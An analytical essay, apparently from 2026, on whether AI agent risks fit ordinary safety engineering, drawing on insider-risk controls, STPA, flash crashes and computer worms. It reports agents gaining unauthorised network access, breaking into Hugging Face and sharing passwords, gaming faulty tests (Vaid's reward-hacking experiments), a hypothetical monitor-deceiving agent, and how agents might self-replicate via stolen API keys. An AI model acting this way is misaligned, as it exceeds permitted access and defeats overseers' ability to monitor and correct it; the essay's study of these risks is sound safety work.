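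One mistake can undo several protections. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests, all of which came from the same outside partner. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the tests to the open internet. The models also lacked the cyber safeguards that come with Anthropic's released products, as is usual in such tests. Leaving those off is reasonable only if the network is closed, and a model that believes it is in a simulation has less reason to hold back, so once the network was open, neither safeguards nor the models' own restraint could be relied on to prevent harm.

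### Engineers already face intelligent opponents

Supporters of the ordinary-risk view can answer that security engineers have always worked against people who study the defences. Card fraudsters test which purchases a bank will decline and adjust. Spies inside a government know its security rules, and an employee who plans to steal knows where the cameras are. Organisations respond by limiting each person's access, requiring a second person to approve large payments, and keeping records that the people being monitored cannot alter.

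Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, applied this experience to AI in October 2026, when he urged companies to treat every advanced model as an insider risk (Constantin, 2026, *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised*). His reason was that any capable actor with access to important systems can make mistakes or be taken over by an attacker, not that models are malicious.

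Nadella wants the limits on what a model can reach and do to sit outside the model, and he listed seven principles. No important outcome should depend on one model alone, and no model should check its own work. Every significant action should leave a tamper-proof record that people can read. Companies should keep testing whole systems, including under attack, and should decide for themselves what a model may access. Audits should not rely on the model under review. An authorised person should always be able to stop a model mid-task. When something goes wrong, the company should quickly tell the people affected.

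Banks learned some of this from cases like Barings, where the trader Nick Leeson also ran the office that settled and recorded his trades. This let him hide losses of more than £800 million until the bank collapsed in 1995. Nadella's advice is sound, though Microsoft would profit if companies took it, because it sells software for managing access and keeping logs. Companies can also follow the advice without first working out whether a model is misaligned, mistaken or under an attacker's control.

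Nadella advises against auditing a family of models with a model from the same family, but this advice is harder to follow than it looks. After the four incidents, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for others. An initial scan picked out 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and nothing else as serious. That is reassuring, but the audit relied on the family of models under review. Human staff could not have read 9.2 million transcripts, and a competitor's model would have needed access to Anthropic's private data.

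The record of insider security also shows that success in that field means limiting the damage from betrayals rather than preventing all of them. Robert Hanssen spied for Moscow from inside the FBI, on and off, for more than twenty years, and the bureau once had him study who the spy might be. Banks accept some fraud and set their fees to cover it. That standard suits the repair agent, whose worst mistakes waste money and time, but it doesn't address the fear of a loss that nobody could recover from, because every precedent comes from an institution or a society that survived its insiders.

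### Copies that share weaknesses

Requiring a second person to approve a payment works because people differ in their willingness to steal. If one employee in a hundred is willing, and one employee's willingness is unrelated to another's, two randomly chosen employees will both be willing only one time in 10,000. A dishonest employee can look for an accomplice, but risks exposure each time they ask someone.

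Copies of one model have the same training and largely the same dispositions. A situation that leads one copy to break a rule may well lead a second copy to approve the violation, even without any planning between them, and the odds move back towards one in a hundred. If the copies can also communicate, as they did in the Hugging Face attack, one copy's discovery can help all the others.

A company can reduce the overlap by using a reviewer from another developer, a simple program with fixed rules, or a person. How much this helps has to be measured, because different developers train their models on much of the same text and by similar methods. Safety engineers already include a number for the overlap in their calculations. They can estimate it for equipment such as valves from decades of maintenance records, but each new generation of AI models may change it.

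The weaknesses that copies of a model share also help the defender. A developer that finds a situation in which one copy misbehaves learns something about all of them, while a bank that catches one dishonest trader learns little about the others.

### An agent more able than its overseers

Organisations supervise people who know more than their managers. A hospital director who cannot judge a surgeon's technique, for instance, can still compare death rates, ask other surgeons and control who uses the operating theatres. Of these checks, only asking other surgeons requires a reviewer with matching skill.

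Some safeguards on agents need an overseer who understands what the agent is doing, such as an engineer who reads its code or a monitor that follows its reasoning. These safeguards weaken as the agent becomes more capable than the overseer. Others don't require that understanding, such as withholding a password, setting a spending limit or unplugging a network cable.

Defenders of the ordinary-risk view could fall back on safeguards that work even if nobody understands what the agent is doing, such as withholding a password. But if the agent can't deploy its repair without the password, the engineer has to deploy it, and must first decide whether it is safe. If the code is too clever for the engineer to follow, the password protects the system only until somebody accepts the agent's work. The company could avoid this entirely only by refusing any work it couldn't check, and it would then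 lose much of the benefit of having a very capable agent.

Checking an answer can be far easier than producing it. The engineer can run the repaired pipeline on old data and compare the results without understanding every line, and a computer can verify a formal proof that no person could have written. The agent's greater ability matters much less where such checks exist. It matters most where the quality of the work becomes clear only later, or where a harmful addition would not change any test result.

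### Accidents without broken parts

The System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes (STAMP), a theory from safety engineering, centres on these questions about overseers. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed it partly because many accidents happen when nothing has broken. In 1999 the Mars Polar Lander probably crashed because its software mistook the jolt of its unfolding legs for a touchdown and shut off the engines too early. The legs, sensors and software had all done what their designers specified.

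STAMP treats an accident as a failure to keep a system within safe limits. A controller, which may be a person, a machine or an organisation, acts on a process and receives feedback about its state. The controller has a "process model", an understanding of how the process behaves. Control can fail because this model is wrong, because feedback is missing or false, or because an instruction is badly chosen or never arrives. In the repair job, the engineer is the controller, and the belief that the agent will ask before deploying is part of the engineer's process model. If that belief is false, the job is unsafe even if no accident has happened.

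System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) turns the theory into a procedure. Its most distinctive step is the search for unsafe control actions, which come in four types. A controller can fail to act when action is needed, act when it isn't, act at the wrong time, or keep an action going for the wrong length of time. In the case of the engineer's power to stop the agent, the engineer might fail to stop it, stop it halfway through a change and leave the data partly updated, stop it too late, or let it restart too soon.

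### An analysis of a surveillance agent

Barrett and colleagues analyzed a hypothetical case in which an intelligence agency uses an AI agent to read suspects' chats and flag any plan for a bombing. The loss to prevent is a bomb exploding in a crowded area, and the hazard is a threat that the agency fails to identify. The controllers are human staff, who check samples of flagged and unflagged chats and compare them with news from other sources. They can retrain the agent, change the terms it looks for, or withdraw it.

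The analysis then looks for unsafe control actions. Staff might leave a failing agent in service, update one that was working well, withdraw it too late, or put it back in the belief that they had fixed it. To explain how these could happen, the analysts go through each part of the control loop:

- The staff may depend on the agent so much that they keep using it despite its errors, or they may miscalculate its error rate.
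- An update may take so long to put in place that plotters change their code words first.
- The agent may have learned in training to value privacy, and therefore hold back flags that would identify someone.
- The agent may predict which chats the staff will sample, behave well on those and disregard instructions on the rest. It may even alter a conversation so that its decision looks correct.

An analyst doing an ordinary hazard analysis can identify the risk that an agent deceives its overseers just by asking how the feedback they receive could be false. Safety engineering can therefore represent an opponent inside the system, and the analysis suggests obvious precautions, such as reviewing a random sample of chats and storing the chats where the agent cannot edit them.

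In a more troubling scenario, the agent discovers signs of a plot that are more reliable than the terms its staff have chosen, so it starts to ignore those terms. The staff notice and force it back to the old method, which makes a missed bombing more likely. They may be unable to tell an agent that knows better from one that has gone wrong. Better discipline will not solve this, because they lack the knowledge to choose the right action.

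Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that they identify possible routes to disaster without estimating how likely each one is, and that they know of no method that guarantees a complete list. They also left out groups of interacting agents, malicious people and AI that improves itself, so the method is untested on something like the Hugging Face attack. They note, though, that analysts have used STPA on organisations, where a chief executive controls thousands of people who together know far more than the executive does. They add that deception by AI may differ in kind from deception by employees in its speed and scale.

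According to Barrett and colleagues, STPA could still be useful if a very advanced AI turned out to be uncontrollable, because it might show designers that no workable control structure exists and that they should not build the system. The usefulness of STPA is therefore weak evidence for either side, since a supporter of the threshold view could use it to argue for stopping.

### Perrow's pessimism about ordinary technology

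The sociologist Charles Perrow came to a bleaker conclusion without considering AI. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), which began from the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, he argued that some technologies will have serious accidents however careful their operators are. The parts of these systems interact in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot see, which Perrow called interactive complexity. The systems are also tightly coupled, meaning that each step triggers the next with little slack, so a small fault spreads before anyone understands it. He called these accidents "normal" because they follow from the design, though they may be rare.

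Perrow also warned that safeguards add complexity. In 1966 a metal plate that the builders had added as a safety measure came loose inside the Fermi 1 reactor near Detroit. It blocked the flow of coolant, and some of the fuel melted.

The ordinary-risk view infers that familiar remedies will manage agent risks because those risks are familiar. Perrow's work is a problem for this inference, because he studied familiar technologies and still wanted society to abandon two of them, nuclear power and nuclear weapons. Even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right that AI is a normal technology, they still have to show that its risks are manageable.

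Agents fit the part of Perrow's description about unexpected interactions well. Nobody at OpenAI planned for the package store to become a message board. How tightly agents are coupled depends more on the operator. A repair agent that waits for approval leaves plenty of slack, while agents that launch other agents and act on their results leave much less. A reactor's designers are constrained by the heat of its fuel, but a company can loosen the coupling by giving each agent its own package store or running a hundred agents at a time instead of ten thousand.

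Leveson and two colleagues objected in 2004 that Perrow had judged engineering mainly by one technique, adding backup parts, when engineers can also remove a hazard or simplify a system. Commercial aviation supports their objection, since Perrow considered it both complex and tightly coupled, yet it has become much safer since he wrote. But airlines fly the same designs for decades and learn from each accident. An AI company may replace its agents several times a year, and some of what it learned about the old ones will no longer apply.

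### How reliable agents have become

Kapoor and Narayanan have tested one part of this themselves. With Stephan Rabanser and other colleagues at Princeton, they took measures from aviation, nuclear power and the car industry and applied them to AI agents. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, define reliability by four qualities:

- consistency, whether repeated runs of a task give the same result;
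- robustness, whether the agent copes with technical faults and changes of wording;
- predictability, whether its stated confidence matches its success;
- safety, which they limit to how often it breaks set rules and how much harm results.

Twelve measures cover these four. To measure consistency of outcomes, the researchers run each task several times, find the success rate *p*, and calculate (2*p* − 1)². An agent that succeeds five times out of five scores 1, and so does one that always fails, because both are consistent. Four successes out of five give 0.36, and three give 0.04. The researchers average this score over all tasks.

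The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released over about two years up to mid-2026. One benchmark had 165 tasks for a general assistant, such as finding information on the web and working with files. The other simulated an airline's customer service, and the researchers used only the 26 of its 50 tasks without known errors. Each agent did every task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions, changed data formats and deliberately made some tool calls fail.

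Over those two years, reliability improved much less than accuracy. It rose moderately on the customer-service tasks and hardly at all on the more open-ended ones. Agents that solved a task once often failed it on another attempt. Most recovered well from technical faults, but many did worse when the same request was reworded. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

Recent models estimated their own chance of success more accurately, although they were not always better at telling which tasks they had failed. They also broke rules much less often, and most of the remaining violations did low or moderate harm. The most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount. Rabanser and colleagues kept safety out of the overall score because an average would hide the danger of an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining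 1%.

This is good evidence for the ordinary-risk view's claim that more capable systems still need ordinary engineering. It has little to do with evasion, because the researchers left out adversarial attacks and alignment. They warn that an agent can be consistent, robust and well calibrated while it pursues the wrong goals. The newest models they tested, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, are also several months old.

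When an agent can try repeatedly, inconsistency hurts the defender more than the agent, even though a long plan gives an unreliable agent many chances to fail. An agent that gets past a restriction half the time has a 97% chance of doing so at least once in five independent tries. An AI monitor that notices half of all escapes has a 3% chance of noticing five out of five. The defender can reverse this advantage by letting one alarm stop every agent, because then the monitor also needs to succeed only once. At OpenAI, an alert in June did reach staff, but they let the test continue.

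### Why METR considers the risk low

A better test of the safeguards would ask what keeps agents from doing serious harm at a company that has most of them in place. METR did roughly this in October 2026, when it reviewed Anthropic's case that its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophe as of July. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with that conclusion as their best guess, but mainly because of the models' limited capabilities and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training.

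The reviewers called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Their review was fairly brief and drew only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

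Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that its models probably lack strong abilities to do harm covertly, that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that the company's precautions would probably stop much of the harm misalignment could cause. Anthropic is least confident in those precautions where they would matter most. If a model were misaligned across the board without anyone knowing, Anthropic considers them only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe.

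The layers also share a possible weakness. Anthropic lists among the report's limitations that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. A model that knows it is being tested could both hide an ability and behave well, which would make the evidence on capability and the evidence on alignment misleading at once. In the terms of the earlier calculation, that would be a common-cause failure in the argument for safety. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, adds that researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to undermine human control, and that good benchmark scores may show only that training taught a model to do well on benchmarks.

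METR's finding doesn't settle the dispute. It supports Narayanan and Kapoor's judgement that agents in mid-2026 were far from causing a catastrophe, but they would prefer to explain this by the limits people place on AI's power. If a company is safe because its agents aren't capable enough to do great harm, that doesn't show whether its safeguards work, and nobody can observe how July's safeguards would have held against a much stronger model.

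Low capability is also a safeguard, but it weakens as developers make their models more capable. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), written with much greater access to the company's private data than before, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low. But it also found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning of the risks from automated AI research.

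## Speed and self-propagation compared with trading failures and computer worms

Ordinary technology has a long record of failures that happen quickly or spread by themselves, but not of evasion by a very capable agent. Investigators documented several trading failures and worm outbreaks in enough detail to show what ended them and what remedies followed.

### The flash crash

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies, fell more than 600 points in about five minutes, then quickly recovered, according to ThinkAdvisor's *SEC Approves Rules Related to ‘Flash Crash’* (2012). Regulators' staff traced the trouble to a large investor's program that was selling about $4.1 billion of futures, contracts whose value followed the S&P 500 share index. The program was set to sell at a pace based on trading volume, with no limit on price. Other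 automated traders passed the contracts back and forth among themselves, which raised the volume, so the program sold faster.

Near the bottom, the price of the futures fell almost 13 points in half a second. An automatic control at the exchange then paused trading in them for five seconds. According to CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange, the pause gave buyers time to enter and change orders, and prices began to rise. CME had an interest in praising its own control, but the regulators' staff also said the recovery in futures began with that pause.

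The pause did not cover individual shares. Some exchanges halted or slowed trading in a falling share while others went on trading it, sometimes at absurd prices. The fall was not broad enough to trigger the market-wide "circuit breakers" that regulators had introduced after crashes in the 1980s. Most prices were back near normal within half an hour of the start. There is no single figure for the loss, which fell mainly on people who had sold at the worst moments. Exchanges cancelled trades at prices 60% or more away from those just before the drop.

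*New Stock-by-Stock Circuit Breakers*, a bulletin from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), describes the first remedy. If a large company's share price moved 10% or more within five minutes, every American exchange had to stop trading the stock for at least five minutes. This rule could only interrupt a series of bad trades. In 2012 the SEC approved a replacement that can prevent them by blocking any trade outside a set price band.

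### Knight Capital

Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares, lost more than $460 million on 1 August 2012 because of one server. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) explains that a technician had installed new software on seven of eight servers and missed the eighth. That server still held a routine that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and a setting meant for the new software switched it back on. The routine split each customer's order into smaller ones and was supposed to stop when a counter showed that the order was complete. Knight had moved that counter in 2005 without testing whether the routine still worked, so the routine kept sending orders without stopping.

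In about 45 minutes, Knight's system turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades, or roughly 1,500 a second. This left Knight with over $6.6 billion of unwanted positions, and it eventually lost about $10 million for each minute of trading.

No automatic control stopped the orders. The account that collected the stray trades had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not linked it to anything that could block an order. Its main risk screen relied on a person watching it, did not display the limits, and lagged when trading was heavy. Before the market opened, Knight's computers sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the old routine, but nobody acted on them. Senior staff saw the positions building as the market opened. Technicians looked for the fault while the system kept trading, and one attempted repair removed the new software from the seven servers where it worked, which set off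 the old routine there too.

Much of this resembles what happened at OpenAI in the summer of 2026, where staff also had an early alert and let the process run. The SEC criticised Knight for its narrow response to an earlier mistake, in which test data had leaked into live trading and cost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but did not ask whether its other systems could send wrong orders. OpenAI's repairs in early July were also narrow. Staff closed the routes they knew about and resumed testing. Knight's router, though, kept making the same mistake and did not search for another way to trade, so disconnecting it was enough to stop it.

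### What an automatic stop needs

If an agent takes 10 harmful actions a second and a person needs 30 minutes to notice and respond, the agent completes 18,000 actions before it is stopped. An automatic stop that acts in 5 seconds would limit it to 50. For an agent ten times as fast, the stop would have to act in half a second to keep the number at 50, which is easy for a computer but impossible for a person. Speed alone therefore fits the ordinary-risk view well, since automating the response can still limit the harm.

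The exception is harm that takes very few actions. An agent can delete the only copy of a database with one command, and stopping it five seconds later is too late. The control has to come before the action, as the price bands of 2012 do, or the company has to keep a copy the agent cannot reach.

A stop also has to sit at a point that all the agent's actions pass through, and it must be able to work without approval. Halting the agent must be safe, even halfway through a change. Most importantly, somebody must have defined the harm in advance, in terms a program can measure. The futures exchange had done this for sudden price moves. The market-wide circuit breakers also had a definition, but for a different kind of crash.

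Trouble is unusually easy to detect automatically in markets, because every trade has a price and a fall of 10% in five minutes looks the same whatever caused it. Agents' actions have no such common unit. In the incidents of 2026, agents posted notes on a public wiki, apparently published thousands of software packages, and, under invented names, pressed a maintainer to accept code. A program built to detect mass deletion would have missed all of these, and each action resembles something people legitimately do every day.

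One partial answer is to count things that many kinds of harm involve, such as money spent, accounts created or passwords used. Another is to set a boundary, so that the session ends if the agent writes to any site outside an approved list. If enforced, the boundary would have stopped all three kinds of behaviour without anyone having to foresee them. This suits a repair agent, which needs only a few systems, but it suits an agent given open-ended work much less well, because nobody can list in advance every site or program the job will require.

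False alarms limit how sensitive a stop can be. If a check wrongly flags one harmless action in 100,000, an agent taking 10 actions a second would set it off about every three hours, and a company running 1,000 such agents would have a false alarm every ten seconds. The company might tolerate pausing one agent each time, but it can let a single alarm stop every agent only when the signal is very clear, such as the use of another organisation's passwords.

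### Two worms

A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another without anyone's help. The Morris worm, named after the graduate student who wrote it, appeared in November 1988 and was the first to cause widespread disruption on the internet. GAO's *Computer Security* (1989), a review by the US Congress's auditors, found that it infected up to 6,000 computers within hours. The internet then had a little over 60,000 computers. The worm damaged no files, but it kept copying itself onto the same machines until they had no capacity left for other work.

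University experts removed the worm from most sites within two days. As lasting remedies, the US government paid for a permanent centre at Carnegie Mellon University to coordinate responses to such attacks, and a court convicted Morris under a recent law against computer crime. GAO warned that a few changes to the program could have caused widespread damage, so both Morris's choices and the defenders' skill helped keep the outcome mild.

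The Slammer worm of January 2003 spread too fast for experts to respond. It exploited a flaw in Microsoft's database software and fitted into a single packet, the unit in which computers send data across the internet. An infected machine could therefore send copies to random addresses without waiting for replies. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) found that the number of infections doubled every 8.5 seconds at first. At that rate, one infection becomes 75,000 in under two and a half minutes, but the worm slowed after about three minutes because its own traffic overloaded the network.

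*Slammer Worm Dissection* (2003) reports that the worm reached more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes and infected at least 75,000. Airlines cancelled flights and cash machines failed, although the worm was programmed only to spread. Within an hour, many network operators had begun to block its traffic. This relieved the congestion, but by then the worm had infected almost every vulnerable machine. Blocking was unusually simple because Slammer used a channel that carried little other important traffic.

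Microsoft had released a patch about six months earlier, and the worm infected machines whose owners had not installed it. Moore and colleagues concluded that administrators could not respond to worms this fast and that defences had to become automatic. The industry moved partly in that direction over the next few years. For example, Microsoft began turning on a firewall by default in Windows, and automatic updates became common.

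### The reproduction number

Epidemiologists describe an outbreak by its reproduction number, *R*, the average number of new infections that each infection causes. If *R* is below 1, each generation is smaller than the last and the outbreak dies out. If it is above 1, the outbreak can grow, though it may still die out by chance while only a few machines are infected.

When *R* is close to 1, a small change can determine whether an outbreak dies out or grows. If *R* is 0.9, 100 infected machines infect 90 more, those infect 81, and the outbreak ends after about 1,000 infections in total. If *R* is 1.1, the fiftieth generation alone has more than 11,000 infections, provided there are still machines left to infect. A worm writer could turn the first kind of outbreak into the second by making the program slightly better at spreading.

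For a worm that picks addresses at random, *R* is the number of addresses an infected machine tries each second, multiplied by the share of addresses that belong to vulnerable machines and by the number of seconds the machine goes on infecting others. In Slammer's early phase, each infected machine tried about 4,000 addresses a second. About 75,000 of the 4.3 billion possible addresses belonged to vulnerable machines, so about one try in 57,000 succeeded, and each infected machine found a new victim roughly every 14 seconds. The table shows what Slammer's initial *R* would have been under different defences.

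| Time before someone or something disconnects an infected machine | Share of vulnerable machines patched beforehand | Reproduction number at the start |
|---|---|---|
| One hour | None | About 250 |
| One hour | 90% | About 25 |
| One minute | None | About 4 |
| One minute | 80% | About 0.8 |
| Five seconds | None | About 0.35 |

Patching 80% of the machines would have been enough with an automatic response within a minute, but even 90% would have fallen far short if people took an hour to respond. These figures leave out congestion and depend on the response reaching every infected machine, which real defences rarely manage. They still show that modest improvements to two safeguards can together succeed where a large improvement to only one might fail.

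A change of degree can therefore have a threshold, as the AI Futures Project argues about AI progress. But defenders can move this threshold by ordinary means, without knowing what the worm's author wanted. The threshold view holds only if there are agents for which no practical mix of patching and disconnection would bring *R* below 1.

### What an agent could add to a worm

Slammer exploited a single flaw, so one patch made a machine immune. An agent could examine each target and choose a suitable method. Suppose it knows ten methods, each of which works on 2% of machines, independently of the others. About 18% of machines are then open to at least one method. If everybody installs a patch against one of the ten, the figure falls only to about 17%. The same patch would have ended an outbreak of a worm that used only that method. An agent that could discover new flaws as it spread would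 be even harder to contain by patching.

A large model's size helps defenders. Slammer was 376 bytes long, while a model with a trillion parameters (the numbers set during training) takes up roughly a terabyte. Sending one copy over a fast office connection would take more than two hours, and running it would require specialised, expensive machines. Few modern equivalents of the 75,000 computers that Slammer infected could run it. Defenders can also block an unexplained terabyte of outgoing data much more easily than they can recognise one small packet.

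An agent could avoid this by copying only its scaffolding and instructions. The model would stay on its developer's computers, and the copies would reach it with stolen API keys. Such copies could be small and spread quickly, but the developer could stop them all at once by cancelling the keys or refusing the requests. That defence would not work for a model whose weights anyone can download, because a criminal could host it privately for the copies to use.

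Evaluations of self-replication test each step separately. In results the UK AI Security Institute published in April 2025, the best model then available was more likely than not to succeed within ten attempts in 15 of 20 groups of tasks, and in 9 of 20 on the hardest versions of the tasks. Those models are long out of date, so the results probably understate what agents can do in late 2026. The results also can't be used to calculate *R*, which would depend on how many real computers were open to the agent and how soon their owners noticed.

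### Cheating that spreads by example

Agents can also spread a behavior without copying themselves. In the Hugging Face attack, agents shared notes and passwords through a message board, and most of those active at the time joined in. It is hard to tell from one incident whether the agents influenced one another or would each have done the same alone. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) separated the two possibilities with 17 experiments on 20,111 agents, fixing each experiment's design and predictions beforehand.

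Each agent received a programming problem in which one test was wrong, so every correct solution failed. The instructions forbade agents to tailor their code to the tests and told them to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent counted as cheating if it got past the faulty test, for instance by returning the wrong answer the test expected. In the team experiments, agents could open a file of their teammates' earlier code, which usually labelled each piece as accepted or rejected.

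When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. When Vaid added a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater, the share that copied the cheat fell from 96% to 68%.

Better checking did not fully stop cheating from spreading. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw those cheats also cheated. The rejected cheats stayed in the record, where other agents could see a method that worked. A company that catches a bad action but leaves it in a shared log may be teaching it to the next agent. Vaid suggests that researchers test whether deleting rejected cheats stops the spread.

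In the largest experiment, Vaid placed agents in networks of 256, where each agent could see the unlabelled code of six neighbours. Vaid planted one agent that always cheated and 64 that were always honest. On one problem, the share of the remaining agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

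That resembles an outbreak with *R* above 1, but only imperfectly. The planted cheater had only six neighbours, about 3% of the 191 remaining agents, so copying it cannot explain why 11% cheated in the first round. Some agents evidently began to cheat on their own. In a separate experiment, 14% cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail, and none cheated when the record was empty. Behaviour that keeps arising independently will persist even if *R* is below 1, because reducing the spread only makes each new outbreak smaller. None of 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem that Vaid gave the networks, so the spread also depended heavily on the task.

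Vaid's results suggest that operators can reduce cheating. Many of the first cheats came from one sentence in the instructions, which told agents that code would count as accepted if it passed the visible tests. Of 68 lone agents that read the sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that had an empty record and no such sentence. Warnings from honest agents also worked if they came early. With one cheater in an unlabelled record, 61 of 80 agents cheated when nobody objected, 12 did after one warning, and 2 did after two. Once the system had accepted a cheat, however, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning. Vaid recommends accepting code only after it passes hidden tests and making sure that warnings arrive before acceptance, both of which would be familiar to an auditor.

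The experiments give less support to testing models one at a time. An agent that behaves well alone may behave badly after reading other agents' work, even if its model and rules stay the same. A company that approved such an agent based on solo tests would misjudge how it behaves in a team.

It is unclear how far the numbers apply elsewhere. About 80% of the agents ran on one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and every task was a programming problem with a faulty test. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 cases and reported the faulty test in all of them. That suggests training can make a model resistant to copying cheats, which would support investing in alignment as well as control. But Vaid notes that another team found the opposite ordering with earlier models, with Claude Opus 4.7 copying cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

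### Attackers, defenders and the time it takes to patch

How far an agent could spread between organisations depends partly on whether AI helps attackers or defenders more. In their 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan find reassurance in earlier security tools, including fuzzers, which feed a program huge numbers of unusual inputs until one makes it fail. Such tools have been "superhuman" at finding flaws for years, and anybody can download them. Defenders still gained more than attackers, because they had the same tools and better access to their own systems, and they made the tools a routine part of writing software.

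Fuzzing is a good precedent for finding flaws, but a fuzzer does only the first part of an attack. Someone still has to turn the failure it finds into a way in, and then decide where to go once inside. That work used to require skilled people, and they were scarce enough that many organisations were safe because nobody with the skills had a reason to attack them. OpenAI's agents did this work themselves when they broke into Hugging Face.

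In their essay, Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that worms and viruses "completely upset" the balance for a time during the earlier transition, when 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites, and that AI might upset it again. Schools, hospitals and power grids would be at particular risk. In September they went further, writing that agents might soon make widespread attacks possible and that the evidence, though not conclusive, was strong enough to justify urgent action. This is more a change of emphasis than a reversal, but it makes the history of fuzzers less reassuring. If attackers get far ahead before defenders catch up, the damage depends on how long that lead lasts and what attackers can do during it.

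Slammer suggests that the delay may come less from finding flaws than from fixing them on every machine. Suppose that owners patch half of the remaining vulnerable machines each month. If attackers take six months to build a worm after the patch comes out, fewer than 2% of the originally vulnerable machines are still open to it. If an agent can study the patch and build the worm in a day, about 98% are. The worm's reproduction number, *R*, is then roughly 60 times as high, so a worm that would have had an *R* of 0.1 and died out almost at once has an *R* of 6 instead.

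Agents can also help defenders write and test patches faster, and some defenders will be able to use the newest models before attackers can. Installing the patches is harder to speed up. A hospital cannot restart a scanner while a patient is in it, and the makers of some older equipment no longer issue updates. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that attackers do not have to wait for an organisation to adopt a new tool. If they are also right that AI will spread slowly through the economy, that may be bad for security, because hospitals and small utilities are among the organisations likely to be slow to adopt it.

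## Whether companies and governments will apply the safeguards

The Slammer worm infected machines whose owners had not installed a patch released six months earlier. The ordinary-risk view faces the same problem, because it relies on organisations to pay for existing remedies and put them in place.

### Reasons to expect care

Narayanan and Kapoor expect companies with unreliable AI to lose business. They also expect organisations to adopt AI slowly where mistakes are serious, often because regulators insist on caution. Their examples, quoted in the AI Futures Project's reply, are the US Food and Drug Administration, which supervises medical devices, and the European Union's AI Act, which sets strict requirements for high-risk uses. Clear legal liability would also push companies to prevent damage by their agents, because they would have to pay for it.

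Narayanan and Kapoor use Epic's sepsis tool to show why such caution is reasonable. The tool missed most cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts, but hundreds of American hospitals were already using it when outside researchers published those results in 2021. The hospitals had been slow to adopt complicated AI, yet they had not checked the AI they bought. Researchers could expose the fault because hospitals record which patients turn out to have sepsis. Outsiders have no comparable records of what happens in an AI company's internal tests.

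### The least cautious adopters

The AI Futures Project thinks hospitals are a poor guide to how quickly people will adopt general-purpose AI. To install a sepsis tool, a hospital's managers have to hold meetings, pay the supplier, connect the tool to their records and train the staff, whereas a doctor can get a chatbot's opinion by typing a question. Individuals therefore adopt general-purpose AI without waiting for their institutions, and often against company policy. In one survey the group cites, the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year.

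Its example of a careless supplier is Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X. In July 2025, after an untested update, Grok called itself "MechaHitler" and produced abuse for hours. The company took it down only briefly, and millions of people went on using it to check facts. If customers punished unreliability as much as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, Grok should have lost more users after such a public failure.

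Narayanan and Kapoor point out that many people can use a technology without using it much. By August 2024, 40% of American adults had tried generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. This is a good argument about productivity, which depends on the average user, but risk can depend on the least careful one. A careful bank is safe when another bank's trading agent loses that bank's own money. However, an agent that attacks other companies' computers harms careful companies too. If 20 companies run such agents and each independently has a 95% chance of taking adequate precautions, the chance that all 20 do so is only about 36%.

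In the AI Futures Project's forecast, the most important adopters are AI companies, governments and armed forces. Narayanan and Kapoor exclude military AI from their claim. AI companies are bound by few rules and are better than anyone else at putting new models to use. A developer testing its own agents faces hardly any of the pressures that slow a hospital's adoption of AI. For example, OpenAI needed no regulator's approval to run ExploitGym, which had no customers who could complain.

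### What the authors' admission costs the argument

In September 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan admitted that they had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions and had neglected risks that arise during development and testing. On one reading, this undermines only their optimism about companies, since OpenAI's failure to switch on its monitors does not show that monitors are ineffective.

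The two admissions are connected, which weakens the argument somewhat further. Narayanan and Kapoor expected companies to be careful mostly because of outside pressures, and those pressures act on products. During a test, a developer may even have a reason to remove safeguards, as OpenAI did to measure everything its models could do. So the original argument gave no good reason to expect a company to be careful in tests, where its most capable agents run first.

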